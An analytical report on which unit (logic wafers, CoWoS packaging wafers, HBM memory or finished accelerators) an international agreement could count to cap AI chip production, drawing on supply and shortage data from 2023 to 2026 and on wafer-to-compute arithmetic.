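# Counting CoWoS packaging and high-bandwidth memory to cap AI chip production

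## How an AI accelerator is made, and what a production cap could count

An AI accelerator is a finished processor package built for training or running AI models. Examples include NVIDIA's H100 and B300 and Google's TPUs. Each package contains at least one logic die, the piece of silicon that does the computing. In most leading designs, several stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside the die supply it with data, and a thin wiring layer underneath, called the interposer, connects them to the die.

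A production cap is a legal limit on how many accelerators, or how much of some accelerator component, manufacturers may make in a given period. Some researchers who write about international agreements on AI see a cap as one way to limit the computing power available for building a dangerous system. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) briefly describes how inspectors would enforce a cap by visiting chip factories ("fabs") and checking that they make no more than a maximum number of chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sorts the policies in eight proposals for international AI agreements and finds production caps in two of the proposals.

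Every cap needs a counting unit, the quantity that its text names and its inspectors check. "Chips" is too vague. Advanced logic wafers, the silicon discs from which manufacturers cut logic dies, are also used in phones, PCs and networking gear, so counting them would cover more than AI. The packaging step that joins logic to memory serves mostly AI, as does HBM, so a cap on packaging or memory might be easier to measure and harder to evade than one on logic wafers. Whether it would be depends a good deal on how the factories make and assemble these parts.

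### One H100, from wafer to package

The H100 is still the easiest accelerator to follow through the supply chain, because it has a single logic die and NVIDIA published the dimensions. Two newer NVIDIA generations, Blackwell and Rubin, have followed it.

TSMC, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer, makes the logic die on a process called 4N. The die has 80 billion transistors and an area of 814 mm² (NVIDIA, 2022). That area is close to the largest anyone can print in one piece, because lithography tools expose a field of at most 26 by 33 mm, or 858 mm² (Patel, Xie and Wong, 2023). *AI Capacity Constraints*, their article for the semiconductor newsletter SemiAnalysis, places production in TSMC's Fab 18 in Tainan, in the same facilities as the N5 and N4 processes used for PC and smartphone chips. An inspector there would have to know the design on each wafer to tell AI wafers from phone wafers.

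Meanwhile, a memory maker produces the HBM. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron do this at scale, and in mid-2023 SK Hynix had over 95% of the market for HBM3, the generation in most H100s. The maker fabricates dies of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, on its own wafers. It then stacks eight dies on a base die that acts as a controller, and connects them vertically through the silicon. Each stack holds 16 GB. The H100 package has six memory sites, but in the 80 GB version only five hold working memory, and the sixth can hold blank silicon for structural support. Each logic die in this version therefore needs forty DRAM dies and five base dies.

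HBM is connected to the processor through an interposer because it needs many short wires. A single HBM stack exchanges data over a path 1,024 bits wide, compared with 64 bits for a module of DDR5, the standard memory in servers and PCs. Five stacks make 5,120 bits, the width NVIDIA gives for the H100's memory interface. The connections must be millimetres long, rather than the centimetres of conventional memory, or moving the data would take too much energy. Patel and colleagues conclude that an interposer is needed because neither a circuit board nor an ordinary package substrate (the base on which a chip normally sits) can carry connections this dense and short.

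TSMC puts all this together with a process called CoWoS, short for chip-on-wafer-on-substrate, which is named for the order of the steps. *AI Expansion* (Patel, Xie and Wong, 2023) describes the main variant of that time. TSMC starts with a blank silicon wafer, etches deep holes into it and fills them with copper. On top it builds layers of copper wiring and tiny pillars capped with solder. The result is a wafer of interposers, which contain no transistors. Machines then place logic dies and HBM stacks that have already passed testing onto the pillars, and an oven melts the solder. Resin fills the gaps and covers the dies. TSMC turns the wafer over, grinds it down to about a tenth of a millimetre to expose the copper at the bottom of the holes, and adds larger solder bumps there. Finally, it cuts the wafer into separate pieces and mounts each one on a substrate, which carries power and signals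 between the piece and the circuit board.

A CoWoS wafer, the usual measure of packaging capacity, is one 300 mm wafer's worth of interposers going through this line. The term covers three variants of the process, according to TSMC's *CoWoS*. CoWoS-S uses the silicon interposer just described, up to about 2,700 mm². CoWoS-R replaces it with polymer and copper traces, and CoWoS-L sets small silicon bridges into a moulded interposer. TSMC recommends R or L for anything too large for S.

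NVIDIA owns none of these plants and relies on at least three sets of companies to make an H100. Its annual report for fiscal 2026 lists TSMC and Samsung as sources of wafers and the three HBM makers as sources of memory. It also names contractors such as Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet, which assemble, test and package the final products.

Making an accelerator also takes months. When the research organisation Epoch AI estimates component use from chip sales, it assumes that the logic wafer was used about 12 weeks before the sale, and the packaging and memory about 8 weeks before. The date on which an accelerator counted towards a cap would therefore depend on the stage of production at which it was counted.

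### Four candidate units

That sequence offers four places to count. For an 80 GB H100 they look like this.

| Unit | Who makes it | What one H100 amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers | TSMC, for nearly all advanced designs | The part of a wafer that an 814 mm² die takes up |
| CoWoS wafers | TSMC | The part of a wafer that one interposer takes up |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | 5 stacks, or 80 GB, or 40 DRAM dies' worth of wafer |
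| Finished accelerators | Assembly and test contractors | 1 |

A production cap could count HBM in stacks, gigabytes or DRAM wafers. Stacks are discrete and easy to count, but they vary in height and capacity. By mid-2023, SK Hynix was already producing a 12-layer, 24 GB stack alongside its 8-layer, 16 GB one. A cap on stacks would therefore encourage manufacturers to build taller ones. A cap on gigabytes would remove that incentive, but inspectors would need to know what is inside each stack. DRAM wafers could be counted at the fab, before stacking begins, but the same three companies also make ordinary memory, so inspectors would need to separate the wafers bound for HBM from the rest.

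A cap on logic wafers could cover all advanced wafers, which would also limit the production of phones and PCs. Or it could cover only wafers that carry accelerator designs, but then inspectors would have to check designs as well as quantities, which is more intrusive than counting alone. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* mentions inspections to confirm that a fab makes only authorised designs, so this second option is not far-fetched.

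To count finished accelerators, an agreement must specify which chip types it tracks, as Koopmanschap and Barten note. Their own analysis excludes consumer graphics chips and general-purpose processors, but they leave open whether those chips could also be used to violate an agreement.

The notes to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, suggest monitoring HBM production, logic fabrication, packaging, testing and server assembly together. A regime of that kind could monitor all of these stages and still define its legal cap in the units of only one.

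### What a good unit has to do

A good unit for a production cap meets four criteria: inspectors can count it, industry uses it for little besides AI, accelerator makers cannot easily replace it, and a given quantity of it corresponds to a steady amount of computing power.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the number of fabs necessary for AI chip production below 20, and Koopmanschap and Barten add that only a handful of packaging facilities and HBM producers exist. They see this concentration as a reason to think monitoring is feasible. The concentration is good evidence that inspectors would know where to go, but weaker evidence that they would count correctly, because they would also need a rule about what to count and when. A wafer yields fewer working units than it has places for, so counting wafers started would give a different result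 from counting good units finished.

Stock held between production stages complicates a cap further. Epoch AI gives the example of Blackwell chips that were half-built at the end of September 2025 and had used logic wafers but not yet any packaging or HBM. In 2023, according to Patel and colleagues, NVIDIA ordered H100 wafers well before it could have them packaged, and TSMC held them in a die bank, a store of nearly finished wafers. A cap on new logic wafers would not cover dies already in the bank, but a cap on CoWoS wafers would, because those dies still have to be packaged.

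It matters what else a capped input is used for, because a cap on a shared input does damage outside AI and so creates political resistance. Other uses also provide cover, since a little extra output for accelerators is hard to see if most of a factory's output is legitimate and uncapped. At present CoWoS and HBM go mostly into AI chips, but only because of how the market has developed. TSMC's early CoWoS customers included Xilinx, which used it for programmable chips in 2012, and some networking and supercomputer chips still pass through the same lines. SK Hynix first shipped HBM in 2015 for a family of AMD gaming cards. AMD later went back to cheaper memory for gaming because HBM brought no clear gain in performance. A sharp fall in the price of HBM, or a new kind of product that needed it, could bring other users back.

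Whether manufacturers could avoid a cap by using substitutes depends partly on how the cap is worded. "CoWoS" is TSMC's trade name for one way of making dense, short connections between dies, and Intel, Samsung and the packaging company ASE have rival methods. Baidu had already gone to Samsung for some of its accelerators by 2023. A cap that named only CoWoS would not cover those methods. A cap on any packaging that joins logic to HBM would, but it would require inspectors in more places. Substitutes also matter for memory, because a limit on HBM restrains computing only to the extent that accelerators without HBM are much worse.

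The requirement of a steady relation to computing power follows from what the agreements are for. They generally care about computing power, and Koopmanschap and Barten describe thresholds stated in operations or in operations per second. Inspectors in a packaging plant count objects. Something has to convert one into the other, and the conversion moves. NVIDIA's comparison of the H100 with its predecessor, the A100, shows by how much:

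| | A100 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Logic die | 826 mm² | 814 mm² |
| Memory interface | 5,120 bits | 5,120 bits |
| Memory | 40 GB | 80 GB |
| 16-bit AI arithmetic, trillion operations per second | 312 | 1,000 (preliminary) |

The H100's die is slightly smaller than the A100's, and its memory interface is the same width, which implies five stacks in each chip at 1,024 bits per stack. The arithmetic rate, however, more than tripled. A cap on stacks or logic wafers would therefore have let computing power more than triple in one generation with no increase in the number of units counted. The arithmetic rate per gigabyte of memory rose only 1.6-fold. Performance can also differ within a generation for the same parts. The H100 version for standard server slots has the same die and five stacks as the main version, but uses fewer of the die's processing blocks and reaches 800 teraflops instead of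 1,000.

A ratio can count as steady even if it drifts, as long as the drift is predictable, because the parties can revise the limit every year or two. A cap works badly when designers can change the ratio at will in response to it. Finished accelerators have an advantage here because inspectors can look up or measure each model's speed and add up the operations per second, which they cannot do with a bare wafer.

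*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an often-used account of why governments might regulate AI through hardware, lists four properties of computing power: it is detectable, excludable (its owner can keep others from using it), quantifiable, and produced by a concentrated supply chain. These claims are about computing power as a whole and do not necessarily apply to each component. For example, an interposer computes nothing, so it is quantifiable in a different sense from a data centre.

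### Why scarcity is a separate matter

Much of the interest in packaging and memory comes from years in which the industry could not get enough of them. It is tempting to infer that a scarce input must be the right thing to cap. The inference fails, and simple arithmetic shows why. For a design like the 80 GB H100, the number of accelerators that industry can complete is

N = min(D, P, M ÷ 5)

where D is the number of working logic dies, P the number of packages that the CoWoS lines can complete, and M the number of HBM stacks. Take some invented figures: 100,000 dies, 80,000 packages and 350,000 stacks. The stacks suffice for 70,000 accelerators, so memory is the scarce input and output is 70,000. Now suppose a law limits logic dies to 60,000. Output falls to 60,000, although dies were the most plentiful of the three. The law has made them scarce. A limit of 400,000 stacks, on the other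 hand, would change nothing until the memory makers expanded, even though it applies to the bottleneck.

Whether a cap binds depends on its level relative to what industry would otherwise use. This was as true of the real market in 2023 as of the invented one. Patel and colleagues reported that TSMC was running its N5 lines at under 70% of capacity while NVIDIA waited for packaging. A strict enough limit on logic wafers for accelerators would still have restrained NVIDIA, despite the spare wafer capacity.

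The scarcest component also changes faster than a treaty could. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, followed by memory. Epoch expects advanced logic to become a more serious constraint over the next few years. Packaging remained as good a unit to count after its shortage eased, because four AI chip designers still took most of TSMC's CoWoS output and the process still did the same job. Similarly, a shortage of 3-nanometre wafers, the class to which NVIDIA's Rubin moves, will do little by itself to make them a good unit. AI's larger share of these wafers would help, since a smaller share would go to other uses. But as long as phone makers buy wafers of the same class, an inspector who counts them will still need to know what is printed on each.

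## Supply estimates: which stages limited output, and how much of each went to AI

In the summer of 2023 the H100 was sold out until the following year, although TSMC had spare capacity on its 5 nm lines. Patel and colleagues attribute this to differences in who else bought from each stage. Phone, PC and ordinary server chips normally filled the 5 nm lines, so weaker demand in those markets left room for NVIDIA. CoWoS and HBM already served mostly AI, so accelerator makers had used up the spare capacity by the first quarter of 2023, and further growth depended on new capacity.

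An input with few users outside AI is easy to attribute to AI, and for the same reason it runs short quickly when AI demand jumps. Some of the packaging that went to other products also served AI. For example, Patel and colleagues name Broadcom's Jericho3-AI, a networking chip that links GPUs into clusters.

Packaging was still short a year later, despite rapid expansion. TrendForce's *CoWoS Production Capacity Reportedly Falls Short of GPU Demand* (2024) attributed this partly to NVIDIA's next generation of chips, Blackwell, which needed larger interposers, so each wafer yielded fewer. The article also listed HBM as a second bottleneck, because each new generation stacked more DRAM dies and SK Hynix's newer dies needed more steps on the most advanced lithography machines.

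### CoWoS capacity since 2023

TSMC does not publish its packaging capacity, so the available figures come from analysts and the trade press. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which documents the organisation's component estimates, collects them as year-end figures in wafers per month. It used a projection of 90,000 to 110,000 for the end of 2026.

Later reports give higher figures. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), which summarises a Taiwanese report from September, gives 130,000 by the end of 2026 and a plan for 260,000 by 2028. Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia, Chipmakers Face Higher Costs?* (2026) cites a similar figure from the newspaper China Times, and 200,000 for 2027. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* cites lower estimates of just over 106,000 for 2026, but a higher target of 227,000 for 2027.

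| Date | CoWoS wafers per month |
|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 13,000–16,000 |
| End of 2024 | 35,000–40,000 |
| End of 2025 | 65,000–75,000 |
| End of 2026 | about 130,000 |
| 2027, planned | 200,000–227,000 |
| 2028, planned | 260,000 |

The two figures for 2026 may not conflict. If capacity rose steadily from 70,000 at the start of the year to 130,000 at the end, it would average about 100,000, close to the lower estimate. Tom's Hardware does not specify whether its number is an average or a year-end level.

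Packaging capacity has roughly doubled or more each year, so the base year of a cap matters a lot. A cap set at the late-2024 level would have removed more than two thirds of TSMC's packaging output by late 2026. Negotiators would also need to agree on the base figure, which only TSMC knows, and for now they would have to rely on press reports of it.

### How much of each stage went to AI

Epoch AI starts its estimates with the number of accelerators that NVIDIA, AMD, Google and Amazon made in each quarter of 2024 and 2025. It uses each chip's specifications to work out how many logic wafers and CoWoS wafers went into them, and the dollar value of the HBM, allowing for production losses. It then divides each amount by the total supply of that component.

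The four companies used 98% of TSMC's CoWoS capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the first quarter of 2025. As TSMC expanded capacity, their share fell to between 83% and 86% for the rest of the year. Their share of HBM rose from 64–68% throughout 2024 to about 85% at the start of 2025 and 97% by the last quarter. Part of the rise came from newer chips carrying more memory, with 288 GB on a B300 compared with 80 GB on an H100. Export controls also contributed by cutting Chinese buyers out of the market.

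The same companies used a much smaller share of advanced logic, at 7.1% of the world's 3–5 nm wafers in 2024 and about 10% in 2025. Epoch AI thinks Apple alone probably bought more 3 nm wafers than all four accelerator programmes together. NVIDIA accounted for 69% of HBM, 58.5% of CoWoS and 7.4% of logic in 2025, so a cap on memory or packaging would affect it before any other company.

Epoch AI has published slightly different figures for these results in several places. The figures above come from the *Methodology*. The data explorer announcement rounds some of them differently, and a separate data page uses an alternative version of the model.

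| Share used by the four designers in 2025 | *Methodology* | Explorer announcement | Data page |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoWoS | about 87% | roughly 80–85% after the shortage eased | over 90% |
| HBM | about 90% | nearly all, in the second half | over 90% |
| 3–5 nm logic | about 10% | about 11% | about 12% |

Most of the gap between the *Methodology* and the data page comes from their supply estimates. The data page assumes that logic dies leave the fab 16 weeks before the finished chip ships, so it compares the chips of 2025 with wafers made between September 2024 and August 2025, when output was lower. It estimates that supply at 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers, while the quarterly figures in the *Methodology* add up to about 3.8 million for calendar 2025. AI's share is 12 per cent of the smaller total and 10 per cent of the larger, which is roughly 400,000 wafers in both cases. CoWoS shows the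 same pattern, with a supply of 580,000 to 625,000 wafers on the data page and about 640,000 implied by the *Methodology*.

The discrepancy hardly affects the choice of counting unit, because every version of the estimate puts AI's share at 80% or more for packaging and memory and around a tenth for logic. It would matter for a cap set as a percentage of world supply, because shifting the assumed production schedule by a few weeks would change the permitted quantity.

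### What is in the remainder

Epoch AI puts everything the four companies did not use in a row called "Other". According to Epoch AI's documentation for the explorer, this row can include more than non-AI use. It can include AI chips designed by Meta, Microsoft, Tesla, Groq, Huawei and Cambricon, which Epoch AI does not track. Some capacity may have stood idle. Contractors may also hold components that no other company records in its accounts, a particular problem for Google and Amazon because outside partners manufacture and package their chips. The row also includes any error in the estimates, which is larger for single quarters than for whole years.

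Epoch AI thinks the remainder for CoWoS in 2025 was probably a mixture of untracked AI chips and packaging lines not yet running at full capacity, so non-AI use would be well under the 13% shown in the row. HBM in late 2024 is a more extreme case, because the remainder was more than a third of world supply and much of it was apparently memory that Chinese companies were buying for their own AI chips before export controls took effect.

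For logic, by contrast, the 10% figure understates AI's share. It is a fair estimate of what accelerators used, because Epoch AI counts only the accelerator itself. Phones and PCs account for most of the remainder, but it also includes the networking chips and central processors (CPUs) that sit beside accelerators in AI data centres.

### Why a high share does not prove a shortage

On its data page, Epoch AI infers from the difference between these shares that packaging and memory were the main bottlenecks in 2025. The inference is sensible because a company that wants more logic wafers can outbid phone makers for some of the other 90%, while one that wants more CoWoS can outbid almost nobody except its direct competitors and has to wait for TSMC to install more machines.

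The shares alone, however, are not enough to determine which stage limited production, partly because the three percentages have different denominators. For CoWoS, Epoch AI divides by capacity, so idle lines would lower the share, and 99% means the lines were full, within the error of the estimate. For HBM, it divides by sales, which excludes unused capacity, so 97% means only that other customers bought very little. If only accelerators used HBM, their share of sales would be close to 100% even in a glut.

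HBM was in short supply in 2025. All three suppliers had effectively sold out, and customers reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix and for the lithography machines to go in them.

There was no general shortage of CoWoS in mid-2025, even though the four designers were still taking over 80% of capacity. Stocks were building up in CoWoS-S, the older variant, while CoWoS-L, which Blackwell uses, remained in short supply. A count that combined the variants would not have shown this difference, and a cap on the total might have left CoWoS-S capacity unused while NVIDIA waited for CoWoS-L.

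A low share does not rule out a shortage either, as 2026 would demonstrate.

### 2026: shortages at every stage

In 2023 SemiAnalysis identified packaging as the real bottleneck. By March 2026 it considered advanced logic the dominant limit and CoWoS tight but easing (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026, *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*).

This happened because every large accelerator programme moved to TSMC's 3 nm process at about the same time. NVIDIA went from a 5 nm-family process for Blackwell to 3 nm for Rubin. Google's TPU v7, Amazon's Trainium3 and parts of AMD's MI400 also use 3 nm, as do the Vera CPUs in NVIDIA's Rubin racks and several of the switches that connect them. Chiam and colleagues estimate that AI, including these CPUs and networking chips, will take just under 60% of TSMC's 3 nm output in 2026. There is enough demand for phone chips and other CPUs to use all of the rest.

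TSMC could not respond quickly because it had run out of cleanroom space, and it has to build a fab shell before it can install machines. In June, TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight* (2026) put 3 nm capacity at 160,000 to 175,000 wafers a month, still below demand. Two more 3 nm fabs in Tainan are due to start volume production in the first halves of 2027 and 2028, as Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026) reports from the company's October investor conference. Packaging tools take seven to nine months to arrive, according to Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*. That is slow for the packaging business but faster than building a fab, which helps explain why packaging caught up in 2025 while logic fell behind.

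The CoWoS shortage eased in early 2026 partly because of the logic shortage. Chiam and colleagues point out that TSMC plans its packaging around the wafers it expects to have, since packaging lines are useless without dies. The easing had ended by July, when TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, called CoWoS capacity "extremely tight" (Wang 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). In September 3 nm, 2 nm and CoWoS were all in short supply, according to *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen 2026). Tom's Hardware reported that TSMC was then considering raising CoWoS prices by up to 20%, which the company had not confirmed at the time of the report.

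Testing time also limits output, but the usual counting units don't measure it. According to Tom's Hardware, Blackwell chips reportedly take three to four times as long to test as the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and Rubin could take up to seven times as long. Longer tests tie up the testers, which holds back finished accelerators even if dies, packages and memory are all available.

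Forecasts are most pessimistic for memory. In its third-quarter results, SK hynix (2026) said it expected demand to exceed supply through 2030 and had long-term agreements for more than half of its production capacity in 2027 and 2028. On the earnings call, it described its DRAM and HBM as effectively sold out through 2029, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029* (2026). *Компания TSMC рассматривает возможность выхода на рынок микросхем памяти для искусственного интеллекта* (2026) reports that Micron expects the shortage to last until at least 2028.

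A seller negotiating prices has reasons to emphasize scarcity, so the dates deserve some caution, and the contracts are better evidence. *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (董, 2026), an account of the same call, reports that the contracts usually run for five years and include deposits. They would also be an obstacle to a cap on HBM, since a cap would disrupt agreements that customers had already partly paid for.

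On the same call, SK Hynix said some customers were reducing their HBM stacks from twelve layers to eight to get more stacks from the same total amount of memory. A shortage of memory dies had pushed designers towards shorter stacks, whereas a cap on the number of stacks would push them towards taller ones. Because a twelve-layer stack holds 50% more dies than an eight-layer one, a legal limit would be safer if it counted gigabytes or dies instead of stacks.

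Output in late 2026 probably has no single limiting stage, because the shortages affect one another. Expensive memory raises the price of phones, people buy fewer of them, and phone makers give up 3 nm wafers that accelerator makers can use. Chiam and colleagues calculate that TSMC could make about 700,000 more Rubin GPUs or 1.5 million more TPUs if a quarter of the 3 nm wafers planned for smartphones in 2026 went to AI. Those chips would need HBM, which is also in short supply. ServerNews' *TSMC направляет «разведчиков» в США* reports that TSMC's planners consider packaging, memory and electricity limits when they decide on new fabs. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* quotes Wei as saying that his cloud customers told him silicon from TSMC matters more than power, but they may have stressed silicon because they were speaking to their supplier.

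### Whether AI's share of 3 nm wafers rescues logic as a unit

As AI takes a larger share of advanced wafers, a cap on those wafers does less damage to phone and PC production, and violators have a harder time passing off AI chips as phone or PC chips. Chiam and colleagues model AI as taking 86% of 3 nm output in 2027, about the same as its share of CoWoS in 2025.

One way to test this is to suppose that a manufacturer secretly makes 10% more for AI than it declares, and to compare that excess with all the other output where it could be hidden. In this example, inspectors count wafers or stacks without checking designs.

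| Stage | AI's share | Hidden tenth as a share of all other output |
|---|---|---|
| 3–5 nm logic wafers, 2025 | 10% | 1% |
| CoWoS wafers, 2025 | 87% | 67% |
| HBM, 2025 | 90% | 90% |
| 3 nm logic wafers, 2026 | just under 60% | about 15% |
| 3 nm logic wafers, 2027 (modelled) | 86% | 61% |

In 2025, excess AI chip production would have been too small to notice among ordinary logic wafers, but nearly as large as all other output in packaging or memory. If the model is right, hiding the excess among 3 nm wafers by 2027 will be almost as hard as hiding it in CoWoS packaging would have been in 2025.

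HBM comes out best in this comparison only if someone counts finished HBM rather than the DRAM wafers it is cut from. Chiam and colleagues' figures imply that HBM will make up about 9% of the world's memory bits in 2026 and need roughly three times as much wafer per bit as ordinary memory. HBM would then take a little over a fifth of DRAM wafers. If a tenth of those HBM wafers were hidden, they would equal about 3% of the wafers used for other DRAM. An inspector at the front of a memory fab therefore has a problem much like that of an inspector at a logic fab in 2025.

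AI's 86% share of 3 nm logic is uncertain because it is a forecast, and outsiders cannot easily check it against the accounts. On its July earnings call, TSMC reported that 3 nm brought in 30% of wafer revenue and 5 nm 33%. It also reported that high-performance computing accounted for 66% of all revenue and smartphones for 22%. But it did not break down each process by customer, and high-performance computing covers ordinary CPUs as well as accelerators. The SemiAnalysis figure also includes CPUs and networking chips, so the accelerators' own share is lower.

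A larger difficulty is that 3 nm is one of several processes used for AI accelerators. Blackwell, made on the 5 nm family, will still outsell Rubin in 2026. The main computing dies of AMD's MI400 are already on 2 nm, and many phone chips are moving there too. If a cap covered only 3 nm wafers, accelerator makers could still use 5 nm and 2 nm. A cap on everything from 5 nm to 2 nm would include the phone chips that had left 3 nm, which would restore much of the opportunity to hide AI chips among them.

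Production capacity is also not fixed to one process. TSMC told investors that it was converting 5 nm tools to make 3 nm wafers and sharing capacity among its 7, 5 and 3 nm lines. According to Chiam and colleagues, it is also sending some steps of 3 nm production to other fabs. An inspector counting wafers at one fab would therefore need to know where each wafer started and where it would finish.

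At mid-2026 capacity, the remaining 14% of 3 nm output is at least 22,000 wafers a month, enough for about 100,000 Rubin GPUs by SemiAnalysis's conversion. That might be acceptable under a treaty meant to limit gradual overshoot, but a treaty meant to prevent even one dangerous cluster would still need inspectors to check which chips are on each wafer.

The politics have changed more clearly. When AI used a tenth of advanced logic, phone and PC makers had good reason to oppose a cap on wafers. In 2026 AI is taking wafers and memory away from them, and Apple has raised MacBook and iPad prices because memory costs more. A cap that applied only to accelerators, or to HBM, would return some of this capacity. Each bit of HBM given up would free enough capacity for about three bits of ordinary DRAM. Memory makers might object less than they would have a few years ago, because ordinary DRAM has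 become about as profitable as HBM, though that could reverse when the shortage ends.

Advanced packaging is becoming less specific to AI, while 3 nm logic is becoming more so. AMD's Venice and NVIDIA's Vera, both server CPUs, will use CoWoS or close equivalents from other companies. According to 聯合新聞網's *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導 CoWoS 外溢帶動 OSAT 需求增5.5倍*, the research firm DIGITIMES expects these two products to drive a 5.5-fold rise in such work at the packaging contractors ASE and Amkor in 2027, to 466,000 wafers. DIGITIMES forecasts demand for TSMC's own CoWoS at 2.165 million wafers that year, so the contractors' share would be about 18% of the total.

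Vera is mainly used alongside NVIDIA's accelerators, so a treaty could reasonably treat it as AI hardware. Venice, however, is a general server processor. If many other CPUs also adopt CoWoS-type packaging, a cap on those wafers will start to restrict ordinary computing, and inspectors in packaging plants will have to tell AI chips from other chips, as inspectors in logic fabs already would. This would be easier in packaging plants, because a package with HBM beside the logic die looks different from one without.

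## Engineering arithmetic: how much computing power a packaging wafer or a memory stack stands for

To convert a cap on packaging or memory into a cap on computing power, negotiators need a table that assigns a number of operations per second to each wafer or stack. To fill it in, they need to know how many working accelerators the counted parts become and how fast each accelerator is. Speed here means dense 16-bit FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second on 16-bit numbers, a common format for training. "Dense" excludes the doubled figures that chip makers also advertise, which apply only when half the numbers in a calculation are zeros in a suitable pattern.

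### From parts to packages

For packaging, the conversion is

packages = CoWoS wafers × packages per wafer × packaging yield

Packages per wafer is the number of interposers that fit on a 300 mm wafer. Packaging yield is the share of packages that work after assembly. Epoch AI estimates a yield of 95–99% for CoWoS-S, the older variant used in NVIDIA's Hopper chips, Google's TPUs and AMD's accelerators. Epoch AI assumes lower yields for CoWoS-L, the variant used in Blackwell. Its separate cost estimate for the B200 uses a range of 65% to 95%.

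A TSMC vice president claimed higher yields, consistently above 98% on the company's largest current packages, according to TrendForce's *TSMC’s 5.5-Reticle CoWoS Reportedly Tops 99% Yield* (2026). (A reticle is the 858 mm² field that a lithography tool can print at once.) TSMC has a commercial reason to advertise high yields, but the low end of Epoch AI's range probably reflects Blackwell's early problems, which a mask change fixed by late 2024. If negotiators assumed a yield of 65% and the true yield was 98%, manufacturers could make about 50% more accelerators than the treaty was meant to allow.

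For memory, the conversion is

packages = HBM stacks × packaging yield ÷ stacks per package

Packaging yield matters here too because nobody can recover the stacks from a failed package. At 97% yield, ten million stacks are enough for 1.94 million H100s with five stacks each. A cap on DRAM wafers would also have to account for the number of memory dies per wafer, the share that work, the number of dies per stack, and losses during stacking.

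The matching formula for logic is

packages = logic wafers × dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield ÷ dies per package

About 65 dies of the H100's size fit on a wafer. Epoch AI puts die yields on advanced processes at 50–85%, falling as dies get larger, and assumes 40–70% for the B200's two dies of roughly 800 mm² each. One logic wafer therefore supplies 32 to 55 H100s or 13 to 23 B200s, before packaging losses. For CoWoS-S, yield introduces an uncertainty of only a few per cent. Packaging wafers are therefore a better basis for estimating chip output than logic wafers, because most defective dies are discarded before packaging.

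Epoch AI warns that die sizes, yields and packages per wafer are estimates, and that errors in them carry through to its results. None of these inputs comes from TSMC's accounts. An inspector in the packaging plant could replace some of the estimates by looking at a wafer.

### How many packages fit on a wafer

Interposers are rectangles cut from a round wafer, so the number that fit depends on their shape as well as their area. Epoch AI lays out the logic dies with an 11 by 11 mm square for each HBM stack, estimates the interposer's size, and fits copies onto the wafer with some loss at the edge.

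The H100's die is about 26 by 31 mm, with three memory sites on each side. Adding a one-millimetre border gives an interposer of 50 by 35 mm. If the outer 3 mm of the wafer is unusable, 28 interposers fit, in rows of 1, 3, 5, 5, 5, 5, 3 and 1.

The B200 and B300 each have two logic dies and eight memory stacks. AnandTech's *TSMC Readies 8x Reticle Super Carrier Interposer For Next-Gen Chips* gives 2,831 mm² as the maximum interposer area for their generation, and lists the B200 and AMD's MI300X among the chips that use interposers of up to that size. A square of that area is about 53 mm across, and 16 of them fit on a wafer.

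Sources differ slightly on the size of the MI300X's interposer. TSMC gives about 2,700 mm² as the maximum for CoWoS-S, while Patel and colleagues put the MI300X's interposer at 3.5 reticles, or 3,003 mm². Only about 14 squares of the larger size fit on a wafer. That size is 6% larger than AnandTech's figure but would reduce output per wafer by 12%, because the last few squares run over the edge. Under a cap on wafers, designers would have a reason to trim a package by a millimetre.

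For Rubin, TrendForce (2026) cites a Taiwanese newspaper report that the package is 5.5 reticles in size and that seven fit on a wafer, or in some cases as few as four. The figure of seven can be checked against a Morgan Stanley forecast reported in SemiMedia's *Nvidia expected to take 60% of CoWoS wafer supply by 2026* (2025), that NVIDIA would use about 510,000 TSMC wafers in 2026 and ship 5.4 million chips, including 2.4 million Rubins. If the other 3 million were Blackwells at 16 per wafer, they would use about 190,000 wafers. That would leave about 320,000 wafers for the Rubins, or between seven and eight Rubins per wafer.

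This check is rough, because NVIDIA's Vera processor also uses some of the wafers and the calculation ignores yield. Zuhair's *NVIDIA’s CoWoS Demand Is Expected to See a Massive Yearly Rise* reports a later UBS forecast of 678,000 wafers and 7.4 million GPUs, an average of about 11 chips per wafer. Morgan Stanley's forecast averages 9 to 11, depending on whether the count includes wafers from other suppliers.

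### A cap of 100,000 wafers

Suppose a treaty permits 100,000 CoWoS wafers a year, roughly one month's output at the capacity projected for the end of 2026. NVIDIA rates the H100 at 989 trillion dense 16-bit FLOP/s and the B300 at about 2,250 trillion. The H100 version used here has 80 GB of memory, and the B300 has 288 GB.

At a 97% yield, 100,000 wafers with 28 H100 packages each produce 100,000 × 28 × 0.97, or about 2.72 million, working packages. Multiplying that number by 80 GB gives their total memory, and multiplying it by 989 trillion operations per second gives their total computing speed. The B300 appears twice because the yield of CoWoS-L is disputed.

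| What 100,000 wafers permit | H100, 97% yield | B300, 65% yield | B300, 95% yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packages | 2.72 million | 1.04 million | 1.52 million |
| HBM in working packages | 217 million GB | 300 million GB | 438 million GB |
| Total dense 16-bit FLOP/s | 2.7 × 10²¹ | 2.3 × 10²¹ | 3.4 × 10²¹ |

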